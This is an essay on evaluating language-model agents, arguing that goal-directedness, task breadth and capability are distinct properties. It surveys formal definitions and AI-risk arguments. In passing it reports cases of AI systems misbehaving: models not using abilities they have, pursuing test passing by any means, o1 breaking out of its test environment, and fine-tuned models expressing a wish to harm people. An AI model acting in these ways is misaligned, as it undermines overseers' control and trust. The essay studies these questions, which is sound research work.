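# Separating goal-directedness from task breadth when evaluating language model agents

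## Breadth, capability and goal-directedness as different properties

A language model agent is a language model that acts in steps, through tools or an environment, and receives the result of each step before taking the next. On its own, the model only turns text into more text. The software around it, called a harness, gives it tools, a memory and a loop in which to act, so it can edit a file, run the program, read the error message and edit again.

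There is no standard definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found that even leading companies stress different things. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the model directs its own process and its use of tools. The paper groups existing tests under five headings: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. The range of tasks an agent can do is not one of them. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) does include that range, which it calls generality, alongside autonomy, the power to affect an environment, and the complexity of the goals an agent can handle.

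Many evaluations report a single figure, the share of tasks the agent completed, which depends on three properties. Task breadth is the range of different kinds of task a system can do competently. Capability is what the system can do when it fully applies itself. Goal-directedness is the degree to which its behaviour centres on bringing about some outcome. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines it more narrowly as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". An agent that abandons a task halfway gets the same mark as one that lacks the skill to finish it, though fixing one problem would not fix the other.

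### Four systems compared

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, is narrow and strongly goal-directed. It plays one board game and pursues one goal, the highest possible probability of winning. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's generality scale, it ranks one step above a system that can do nothing. Their scale for goals measures how complicated a goal a system can handle, not how steadily the system pursues it. ChatGPT-3.5 ranks above AlphaGo on that scale because it responds sensibly to many complicated requests, even though its replies don't all serve one outcome as AlphaGo's moves do.

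A text predictor with no assigned task shows the reverse pattern, breadth without goal-directedness. Developers first train a language model to continue documents of every kind, which produces a base model, before any training as an assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain that this makes the model broad because continuing a worked multiplication requires the algorithm for multiplying, continuing the record of a chess game requires the rules of chess, and continuing a story about people requires a model of how people behave. In one of their examples, a base model continues a story about Linda, who wants a reference from her former colleague David for a job that he secretly wants himself, and the model has David write a lukewarm one. The goal in that passage is David's, and the same model would produce a character with the opposite aim if given a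 different opening. Shanahan and colleagues (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, concluded that the underlying simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, although a character it plays can appear to have them.

Such a predictor also makes a poor agent if it is used by simply taking the action it predicts a capable agent would take. The capable agents in its training data had observed things that the text leaves out, so the model may act as if it had made observations that it never made. Douglas and colleagues (2024) argue in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* that further training on the model's own simulated actions can, and often does, resolve this. It is therefore fair to call the untuned predictor weakly goal-directed, but this is a poor guide to what developers can build from it. Even the description of the predictor is open to dispute.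 Marks and colleagues describe two opposing views, one in which the model has its own agency and plays its characters for its own reasons, and another in which it is a neutral engine that runs them. They do not claim to know which is right.

A small lookup table is neither broad nor goal-directed. A program that stores two hundred countries with their capitals and prints the matching entry does one thing, and its behaviour does not adjust to whether the answer served any purpose. The reactive agents that Lassiter and Bent describe are slightly more elaborate. They respond to stimuli by fixed condition-action rules and can act only in situations that the designer considered beforehand. The size of the table matters because one with an entry for every possible Go position could copy AlphaGo move for move, and an observer who saw only the moves could not tell the two apart. Whether that giant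 table would have a goal depends on the definition of agency.

The fourth case is Claude Fable 5.2, a current frontier agent that Anthropic released in November 2026. It is broad by any ordinary standard. The results in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) cover software migrations, three working electronic devices, two open problems in the physics of black holes, and a formalised proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 30 hours. It is harder to say how strongly the agent pursues the goal of a particular task. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has sections on choosing an effort level, on turns that end before the work is done, and on caution that builds up. The guide doesn't give rates for these behaviours, and an early stop may come from a misread instruction as easily as from weak pursuit of the goal. But it does show that goal-directedness varies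 with settings and prompts, so an evaluator has to measure it rather than infer it from the list of achievements. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that tools and memory can change an agent's profile while the underlying model stays the same, so any such measurement applies to a model in a particular harness.

### Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence

The best-known attempt to put breadth and goals into one formula predates language model agents by many years. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began from definitions that psychologists had proposed and distilled them into a sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then gave it a mathematical form:

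$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent's policy, a possibly probabilistic rule that maps what the agent has observed to its next action. Each μ is an environment, which responds to actions with observations and rewards, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected return in μ, the total reward it collects there on average. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The factor in front of V halves with every extra bit, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. The sum Υ is the agent's universal intelligence.

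The environment μ provides the rewards and the agent's objective is to collect them, so there is no separate symbol for a goal, and a new goal means a new μ. For example, chess that rewards winning and chess that rewards losing are different environments.

Specialised programs score badly under this formula. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which has a very high V in chess and a low V everywhere else. Chess is fairly complex and so has a small weight, which makes Deep Blue's total very low. A crude learning program scores higher by collecting a little reward in a great many simple environments. It keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations, and takes the best-looking action 90 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise. The ranking is sensible as a measure of generality, but the score is a poor measure of goal pursuit, since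 Deep Blue's relentless play for a win adds very little to it.

A small calculation shows the merging. Suppose only two environments, A and B, matter, and each has K = 2 and therefore a weight of one quarter.

| System | Return it could earn in A and B | Return it does earn in A and B | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, fully applied | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.25 |
| Broad, moderately able, fully applied | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 |
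| Broad, highly able, half applied | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 |

Someone who saw the two separate returns could pick out the narrow system. The other two would still look identical, because they differ in what they could have earned, which the formula does not include. Legg and Hutter left it out because, they wrote, an agent might be intelligent in the abstract and have no objective to apply its intelligence to, but that intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. This is a defensible simplification for a definition of intelligence, but an evaluator needs to know what an agent could have earned to tell whether it failed because it could not do the task or because it did not pursue it.

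Nobody can compute Υ for a real system, because no procedure computes K for every environment. A follow-up paper, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), treats the formula as a theoretical definition unsuited to direct use on real agents. Ordinary benchmark averages have the same ambiguity, because they are the same kind of sum, taken over a finite list of tasks with weights that the benchmark's designers chose. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that evaluators should measure generality and stop referring to intelligence. It makes a related objection to averages, that two systems can have the same mean even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. It proposes measuring how success changes with difficulty. This would distinguish those two systems, but a model that gives up early on hard tasks may still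 have the same success curve as one that cannot do them.

### Given, acquired and self-selected goals

A given goal is one that the prompt states, such as repairing a program or building the tallest tower from a set of blocks. Most benchmarks test goals of this kind, and the evaluator knows in advance what counts as success.

An acquired goal comes from training and may not appear in any prompt. AlphaGo's pursuit of a win is an obvious example. Language models acquire goals less directly. According to Marks and colleagues, the training that follows the prediction stage refines one character, the Assistant, including its preferences and goals, and can also change behavior it didn't target. Models that researchers had trained to write insecure code in response to simple requests later expressed a wish to harm people, although no one had trained them to do so. However, what a model writes about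 its goals is weak evidence of what they are. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about a secret goal, the model continued by writing that the goal was to make paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that training had encouraged this goal, and attribute the answer to stock AI characters in the text the model learned from.

A self-selected goal is one the system adopts while it acts. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a capuchin monkey, whose goal of finding food is set by nature. The monkey learns from its peers to crack things open with a stone, and an animal that learns this way can form new goals of its own while pursuing the original one.

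Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, tested which goals language models choose for themselves. In each of 144 free rounds, a player picks one of six potions, guesses its recipe of two or four ingredients and learns whether the guess was right. A surprise test on all the potions follows. The 175 human players spread their choices over the potions and gradually learned the recipes. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B favoured the easy two-ingredient potions more than people did, and most of the five models tended to pick the same potion repeatedly. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the human pattern. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B had higher success rates than humans during the free rounds, but their rates dropped sharply in the test. A player who solves one potion and keeps brewing it succeeds nearly every time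 but learns almost nothing else, so a high success rate at self-selected goals can go with very little breadth.

Models also behave differently when they are given no specific task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each for ten cycles, gave them a memory and told them they could do what they wanted. GPT-5 and o3 took up projects in every run. One o3 agent spent its run inventing a variant of an ant-colony search algorithm, writing code for it and looking for bugs. Claude Opus 4.1 reflected on its own nature in all three of its runs. However, each system was described as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told to choose what to explore, so the prompt supplied part of the goal. The study had only three runs per model, all from 2025, so it is better evidence that these tendencies exist than of how strong they are today.

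One run can contain all three kinds of goal. An agent told to repair a program may also have a tendency from training to make tests pass by any means, and may decide during the run to build a tool that nobody requested. Poor results on the given goal therefore do not show that the agent is not goal-directed, because its behaviour may serve one of the other two goals.

### Why an evaluator needs the properties apart

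Separating these properties is useful first for predicting whether a model will succeed at a task. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) distinguished what a model can do from its propensities, or how it tends to behave, and found that the two together predicted success better than either did alone. In one of their examples, a model chooses between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars, and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. The second option is worth most on average, but a model that is too risk-seeking or too risk-averse will not choose it, however good its arithmetic. Their experiments covered traits such as risk aversion but not goal-directedness, so applying their finding to goal-directedness is an analogy. There is direct evidence of underperformance, though it comes from models of early 2025. Everitt and colleagues found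 that most models they tested did not fully use abilities they had shown on simpler subtasks. This shortfall is visible only when the score accounts for what the model can do.

The distinction also matters for judging risk, because high goal-directedness is not always good. Everitt and colleagues observe that a system must be strongly goal-directed before it will use unsafe or unethical means to reach a distant goal, and that many ethical rules require only partial goal-directedness, such as making money but not by fraud. Breadth affects how far the damage could spread. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect a specialised agent to cause trouble mostly inside its own domain, and a general one to carry risks from one domain into another. A strongly goal-directed Go program and a broad assistant that drops its tasks halfway therefore need different safeguards, and an agent that is both broad and strongly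 goal-directed needs more than either. To tell these agents apart, an evaluator has to measure goal-directedness as well as capability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) treats rigorous methods for measuring goal-directedness as a precondition for any confident claim about an agent's goals.

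## Why breadth and goal pursuit might go together, or not

Researchers disagree about whether breadth and goal-directedness increase together, as distinct properties such as height and weight do in people. Some expect any system that succeeds at long, varied tasks to pursue goals strongly. Others think developers can build broad systems that have no goals of their own, and a third group expects systems to become less consistent as they become able to do more. Most of these arguments predate today's agents and few include a test, so evaluators have to work out what they should see if each one is right.

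### Soares on wanting and long tasks

Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk non-profit, made a well-known case for a link between breadth and goal pursuit in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He uses "wanting" in a behaviourist sense. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle, whatever is going on inside it. People don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

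Soares argues that the planner of a long task, such as a large engineering project, cannot fully observe the world, so plans go wrong, and a plan that covered every possible surprise would be too big to write in advance. The system therefore has to notice each problem, get around it and return to the same target. If it switched targets after every setback, it would rarely reach its original one. Soares concludes that succeeding at such tasks and wanting, in his sense, are more or less the same thing.

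He adds a second, more worrying claim, with less argument, that the goal an agent acquires need not be the one anybody asked for. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans came to want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and they invented birth control once they could.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the discussion of the essay that a system can be good at working out which action would produce X without wanting X. The same system may work just as well towards Y if asked about Y. If so, whoever writes the prompt controls what the system wants. Another commenter pointed to chess programs, which plan well but do nothing when someone flips the board over. A third distinguished the ability to pursue goals from having a goal, since a person can pursue an arbitrary goal for a while without devoting their life to it.

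Defenders of Soares answered that it matters where one draws the boundary of the system. A model that only answers "what should be done next?" may have no goal, but a program that keeps asking it and carries out the answers can pursue a target despite many obstacles. This is a good reason to test the model together with its harness, though it leaves open whether the system would pursue the same target under a new prompt.

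An evaluator can test that by changing the prompt. If Soares's first claim is right, models that succeed at long tasks full of surprises should also return to their target after an interruption, and no model should be good at one and poor at the other. If the second claim is also right, models should keep pursuing some target even when the prompt asks for something else. Christiano's objection suggests that a new prompt could completely redirect even a very skilled model.

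This argument risks being circular, and Soares himself calls his point almost tautological. If wanting means reaching an outcome despite obstacles, and long tasks consist largely of obstacles, then a score for wanting is partly a score for the ability to do long tasks, and vice versa. An evaluator therefore needs separate tasks for the two. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) takes a step in this direction by comparing results on simple tests of persistence and adaptability with success at software tasks, but it treats persistence as a capability rather than an inclination.

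The same discussion shows how hard goal-directedness is to measure. One participant gave a 70 per cent chance that by December 2025 AI systems would write novels that blinded raters liked at least as often as a random novel from an American bookstore, and was fairly confident that such systems need not have any general goal-directedness. Another replied that the prediction carefully defined success at writing a novel but gave no way to measure whether the system was still as tool-like as GPT-4, which was the point in dispute. Soares's starting premise, that AI was poor at long tasks, is now out of date. Claude Fable 5.2 formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, so evaluators can now look for the wanting that Soares expected to come with the ability to do long tasks.

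However, a weak result on one goal would not refute Soares. As a review of his essay observed, a system may want a distant outcome but also want to act with integrity, and it may put integrity first when the two conflict.

### Branwen on agents and tools

A different argument for a link depends on competition. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed that advanced AI could remain a tool. Google Maps, for example, finds the best-scoring route and displays it, and the driver decides what to do. An agent would find the best action in the same way and then carry it out. Gwern Branwen replies in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to agents on both cost and intelligence.

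One argument is that people slow systems down. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, no improvement to the program can make the whole system more than twice as fast. People also came to hold programs back in chess. Teams of a human and a program once beat programs alone, but by about 2007 the humans were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

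Gwern considers the argument about intelligence more important. A system that can choose what to look at learns more from the same effort, just as a medical trial that can stop early may need fewer patients to reach its answer. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, which is a tool's task, and became superhuman only after playing against itself. There is also a short proof that agents can always match tools. Because an agent can choose not to act, it does as well as a tool where action is useless and better where action helps. Gwern adds that this requires the agent to have enough data to learn when acting is useless and to look far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile.

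This is a strong case for systems that act, but a weaker one for systems with steady goals. Gwern counts almost any choice an algorithm makes as an action, including which part of an image to process and how long to compute. A program can make those choices well and still abandon a user's project halfway through. Language models also complicate the history, because much of their breadth came from predicting text, before developers added tools and a loop.

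If Gwern's argument is right, a model with tools and freedom to choose its next step will outperform the same model without them, on both factual questions and practical tasks, and the broad systems people buy will increasingly be agents. An evaluator could confirm both predictions without learning whether agents keep to their goals.

### The world-model theorems

Richens, Everitt and colleagues have proved theorems that might seem to establish a link between breadth and goal pursuit. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to reach a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, meaning a set of predictions about what will follow from each action.

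Their agent is a policy that takes two inputs, the history so far and a goal ψ, and returns an action. For every goal with at most n steps, it must satisfy

$$P(\psi \mid \pi) \ge (1-\delta)\max_{\pi'} P(\psi \mid \pi')$$

The left side is the probability that the agent π reaches the goal, and the maximum on the right is the probability for the best possible agent. The number δ is the permitted failure rate. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, π must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

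In the proof, a questioner extracts the agent's world model by offering it choices. Suppose a door opens on 30 per cent of pushes, and the questioner does not know this. The questioner gives the agent a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways, and the agent's first action commits it to one. It can press a left button and then see the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or press a right button and then see the door open more than k times. As the questioner raises k from zero, an agent that always picks the likelier option switches from right to left when k reaches 30. The questioner can infer from the switch that the probability is about 0.3. Repeating this for every state and action gives the whole model.

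Real agents make mistakes, so the estimate has an error. If p is the true probability, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the choices of an agent that can handle goals of 51 steps reveal the probability to within about 0.11. At 201 steps, the error is at most about 0.05. Longer goals therefore require a more accurate model, even from an agent that often fails. But Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can extract any useful model from the choices of an agent that cares only about what happens immediately after its first action, even if those choices are perfect.

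The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes these last two assumptions, although its result for randomised agents requires δ to be below one half and gives a less accurate estimate. The paper also reduces the number of goals that the agent must be able to reach.

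An earlier theorem concerns a different kind of breadth, in which the goal stays fixed and the environment changes. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) gave the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment, and who has to make good decisions there without trial and error. They proved that an agent that does well under a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. The proof covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not alter the relevant part of the environment, such as classifying an image, although they expect it to extend further.

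Neither theorem shows that breadth creates goals. The 2024 paper defines agents as goal-directed systems that adapt. In the 2025 paper, the goal is an external input, ψ, and the paper assumes the agent is already good at reaching it. The same policy would open a door on one request and keep it shut on the next, and the definition does not cover what it would do without a request. The proof shows that success at goals implies a world model, but it does not show the converse.

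Richens and Everitt also proved that an accurate causal model is enough to find a good policy for any objective defined on the same environment, which suggests that breadth and goal pursuit could occur separately. Because such a model serves every objective equally well, it does not favour any of them. An evaluator who finds an accurate world model inside a language model has learned something about the language model's capability but very little about what, if anything, it pursues. The more recent *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise treats the goal as an input to the policy, and says only that generalist agents may benefit from learning world models.

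### Broad systems with no goals of their own

If a world model does not automatically come with a goal, developers might try to build one without a goal. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed such a system in 2025, called Scientist AI. One part forms theories to explain data, another uses those theories to answer questions, and both account for uncertainty. The system is meant to understand the world without pursuing any particular outcome in it. It could still be extremely broad, since it could answer questions on almost any subject.

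One participant in the discussion of Soares's essay argued that a predictor cannot alter its training data while it learns from them, so there is no obvious reason for training to produce a system that tries to change the world. The reply was that designing a fusion power plant requires foreseeing obstacles and revising plans, which may involve much the same reasoning as an agent's. Gwern raises a related concern that a sufficiently intelligent tool will contain its own planners and search processes, which may find dangerous ways to achieve their goals.

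The proposal does suggest a clear test, in which an evaluator keeps the evidence for a question the same but changes the consequences of the answer. For example, the system might estimate the probability that a bridge is unsafe, once when nobody will act on the estimate and once when the system's operators will shut it down if the estimate is high. A system that only predicts should give the same estimate both times, provided that its answer cannot affect the bridge. If the two estimates diverged as the system became broader, that would be evidence against separating the two properties in this way.

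In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed a different way to separate breadth from goal pursuit. In his model, called comprehensive AI services, general ability belongs to a large collection of systems, each of which does a bounded job such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some of the services develop new services, so the collection can keep growing broader without any member acquiring a general goal. Gwern describes the report as an argument that narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agency.

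Drexler did not claim that agents are harmless or that nobody will build them. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying of worries about agents that "their importance is assumed, not debated". The essay also points out that tools are likely components of agents, so anyone who has the tools can probably assemble an agent.

Under Drexler's model, adding services should broaden the collection without changing each service's goal-directedness. Evaluators again face the difficulty of deciding where to draw the system's boundary. A coordinator that calls on a thousand narrow services until it has finished a project could score high on goal-directedness even if every service scored zero. The model is therefore easiest to test one service at a time, but the risk may depend on the whole collection.

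### Shah on coherence

Another argument for expecting goals in advanced AI came from decision theory. Someone who would pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for cocoa, and a third to swap cocoa for tea ends up with the original tea and three pence less. Theorems by von Neumann and Morgenstern and others show that an agent whose choices satisfy a few consistency conditions, such as not having circular preferences, behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes. Since an intelligent system would presumably avoid losses like the tea drinker's, many people concluded that it would maximise expected utility and therefore pursue goals.

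Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, denied that the last step follows. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, sets out Shah's reasoning in two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to each twitch it makes and 0 to everything else it could have done, but nobody would say that it has a goal.

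Fernandez accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but thinks it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also disagrees with Shah, but defends a weaker conclusion than the original coherence argument. She argues that there is a force pushing systems towards goals, which doesn't guarantee that they end up with them. If she is right, systems should tend to become more goal-directed during training or self-correction, whereas the original argument implies that every broad, intelligent system has goals.

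Shah's point matters for measurement because an evaluator who may choose any utility function after seeing the behaviour can count any system as goal-directed, including the twitching robot. A useful test has to limit the candidate goals beforehand, for instance to outcomes in the world that the evaluator can describe briefly.

### The economic reply

Shah's argument rebuts a proof that advanced systems must have goals, but people may build them with goals anyway. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah says economic efficiency makes it quite likely that a superintelligent system would be goal-directed by default. He thinks developers could still change this. One alternative he suggests is a system with common sense that people can give goals in ordinary language.

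*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives a less hopeful view of the alternatives. It says that training AI systems to be more effective also tends to make them more driven, whether or not their developers want this. It cites a test in which OpenAI's o1 broke out of its environment to fix a fault in the test itself. It adds that companies are deliberately making their systems more agentic because customers want it.

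If effectiveness itself makes a system more driven, goal-directedness should rise as training improves performance, even when nobody rewards persistence. If goal-directedness comes from customer demand instead, it should depend on whether developers trained the system to act as an agent, and two equally broad models could score very differently on it.

Simply comparing products cannot separate these causes. Suppose training as an agent raises a model's goal-directedness score from 0.3 to 0.8, breadth has no effect, and developers give this training to nine out of ten broad models but only two out of ten narrow ones. The broad models would then average 0.75 and the narrow ones 0.40, with the whole difference due to the training.

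| Group | Share trained as agents | Average goal-directedness score |
|---|---|---|
| Broad models | 90% | 0.75 |
| Narrow models | 20% | 0.40 |

The broad models appear far more goal-directed, but only because of how developers chose to train them. To find out whether breadth matters, an evaluator would have to compare broad and narrow models that had the same kind of training. Even a strong correlation between breadth and goal-directedness across commercial models (discussed in a later section) is therefore weak evidence for Soares's view.

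### More possible actions, less consistency

All these arguments allow a system to keep or gain consistency as it becomes more able. Alexander Hägele, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues gave a reason to expect the opposite in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They treat a language model as a dynamical system, meaning one that moves from state to state according to a rule. Each word or action the model produces changes its context, which shapes what it produces next. An optimiser is a dynamical system whose states keep moving towards one fixed objective. Very few possible rules produce this behaviour, so training has to instil it, and the number of constraints this requires can grow rapidly with the number of ways the system's state can vary.

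The range of actions matters because it affects how rare consistent goal pursuit is among possible policies. Suppose a system faces ten situations, and in each one exactly one available action leads towards the objective. With two actions per situation, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible policies, and only one makes progress every time. With four actions per situation, there are 4¹⁰ policies, a little over a million, and still only one does, so the consistent optimiser is about a thousand times rarer.

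However, training favours policies that succeed rather than picking them at random, and a model that has learned one general rule can apply it in thousands of situations without a separate constraint for each. More actions can also mean more ways to recover from a mistake, which is the skill that Soares expects long tasks to develop. The calculation excludes such recovery because it allows only one good action in each situation. It also fixes the objective in advance. If any utility function were allowed, Shah's construction would show that each of the million policies optimises some utility function.

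The argument is therefore better as a warning against assuming consistency than as a forecast that it will decline. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* reaches a related conclusion by different reasoning. According to that essay, intelligent systems mostly carry out computations that were associated with good performance in the past, and it is unnatural to describe them as having a fixed final goal. Such a system could be very capable in familiar situations but act on conflicting tendencies in new ones.

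If greater capability does reduce coherence, a broader model should vary more between runs of the same task, and measuring bias and variance can distinguish this from a consistent error. The evaluator has to compare the runs' outcomes as well as their steps. If ten runs repair a program in ten different ways, their methods are inconsistent but they reach the same goal, and Soares would count that as a sign of wanting. It would be much better evidence for Hägele and colleagues if the runs ended in ten different outcomes, none of which the task required.

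## Choosing a behavioural or causal definition of agency

An evaluator who accepts any description of a goal will count almost any system as an agent, as Shah's twitching robot showed. The evaluator therefore has to decide what counts as pursuing a goal before measuring how strongly a system pursues one. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) quotes a complaint from 1995 about the lack of a standard definition. Two kinds of definition are precise enough to test. Under a behavioural definition, a system is an agent if a goal helps to explain or predict what it does. Under a causal definition, it is an agent if it would act differently when its actions had different effects.

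### Dennett's intentional stance

The best-known behavioural definition comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways to predict what a system will do in *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981). An observer taking the physical stance uses the laws of physics and the system's material make-up. An observer taking the design stance assumes the system works as its makers intended, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. An observer taking the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

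For Dennett, a system really does have beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent that has them yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. In chess, for example, a player usually has many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen worth considering, so assuming that the opponent wants to win rules out most of the others.

Dennett answers the objection that the strategy works on everything, even a lectern, which behaves exactly as if it wanted to stay where it is. He argues that attributing this desire to the lectern adds no predictive power, because the observer already knew it would do nothing and chose the desire to fit. Attributing a goal to the twitching robot fails for the same reason.

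A thermostat is a harder case because an engineer can predict its behaviour just as well without attributing to it a desire for a certain temperature. Dennett denies that having a goal therefore depends on the observer's ignorance. He imagines Martians who can calculate the motion of every particle on Wall Street. They could predict the exact finger movements of a broker ordering 500 shares, yet fail to see that countless other movements would have led to the same purchase. That pattern exists whether or not anyone needs it to make predictions, so how well the intentional stance works is a matter of fact, even though observers may choose whether to adopt it.

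Jonathan Bennett proposed a stricter condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. No single chemical mechanism accounts for all of this behaviour and nothing else, but the goal of getting food unites it. A thermostat closes its switch by the same mechanism every time, so a goal adds little to the explanation. An evaluator can apply this idea by checking whether an agent reaches the same outcome by different routes. A coding agent that repairs a program by editing a file, restoring an old version or replacing a library is more plausibly goal-directed than one that always runs the same script.

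### Comparing agent and device hypotheses

Dennett gave no formula for how well the stance works. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, supplied one. They describe a device by a rule that maps its inputs to its outputs, and an agent by the function it tries to maximise. Any system fits both descriptions to some extent, so they compare how probable each makes the system's trajectory, the recorded sequence of its inputs and outputs. If the observer starts out thinking the two descriptions equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

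$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{trajectory}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Here M<sub>g</sub> is the probability of the observed actions under the agent hypothesis, averaged over a set of possible goals, and M<sub>d</sub> is their probability under the device hypothesis, averaged over a set of possible rules.

Suppose a warehouse robot makes five turns, each of which had a probability of 0.8 if the robot is heading for the loading dock and 0.5 if it is only reacting to walls. Then M<sub>g</sub> is 0.8⁵, or about 0.328, and M<sub>d</sub> is 0.5⁵, or about 0.031. If both explanations were equally likely at the start, the probability that the robot is an agent is 0.328 / (0.328 + 0.031), or about 0.91. If the initial probability of agency was only 0.1, the result is about 0.54.

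After ten turns of the same kind, the figure would rise from 0.91 to 0.99, although the robot would be pursuing the dock no more strongly than before. The result is a graded measure of the observer's confidence. To measure how goal-directed a system is, an evaluator needs a different score, such as maximum entropy goal-directedness, a graded successor. The next section explains this score and Rajcic and Søgaard's objections to measuring goals from behaviour.

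Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle moving through a small grid with four coloured balloons, which were its possible goals. The device rules could use only the triangle's last move and the type of cell in front of it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent hypothesis as under the device hypothesis. When it ran in circles, or turned whenever it met a wall, the device hypothesis explained its path much better. The method gave a probability of 0.92 that a triangle moving at random for 100 steps was a device. It has no third category, so "device" covers both rigid reactions and random movement.

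In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The agent hypothesis was favoured only if it allowed goals to change during the run. A system can therefore count as an agent under this method even if it abandons its first goal, so the method is a poor test of persistence unless the evaluator rules out such changes.

The verdict also depends on how much prior probability the observer gives to complicated rules. AlphaGo's policy network proposes moves without any search. Its weights fully describe it as a device, but that description is very long, while the agent description, "it wants to win at Go", is very short. Orseau and colleagues suggest halving a rule's prior probability for every extra bit in its description, as Legg and Hutter did with environments. This favours the shorter description, so a purely reactive network can still qualify as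 an agent.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this approach considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adjust if the pipe were wider, whereas a firm that sets a price to maximise its profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues therefore define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. They add that the earlier method has trouble with very simple choices, because the description of a yes-or-no decision is already too short for a goal to shorten it.

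Their running example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. The mouse's choice D, its position X and whether it gets the cheese, U, are object-level variables, which describe what happens in a single trial. Each has a mechanism variable that determines how it comes about. The mechanism is the slipperiness p for X, the cheese probability q for U, and the mouse's decision rule for D.

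If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The table shows what happens when an experimenter changes the mechanisms.

| Intended direction reached (p) | Cheese on the right (q) | Chance of cheese, going right | Chance of cheese, going left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
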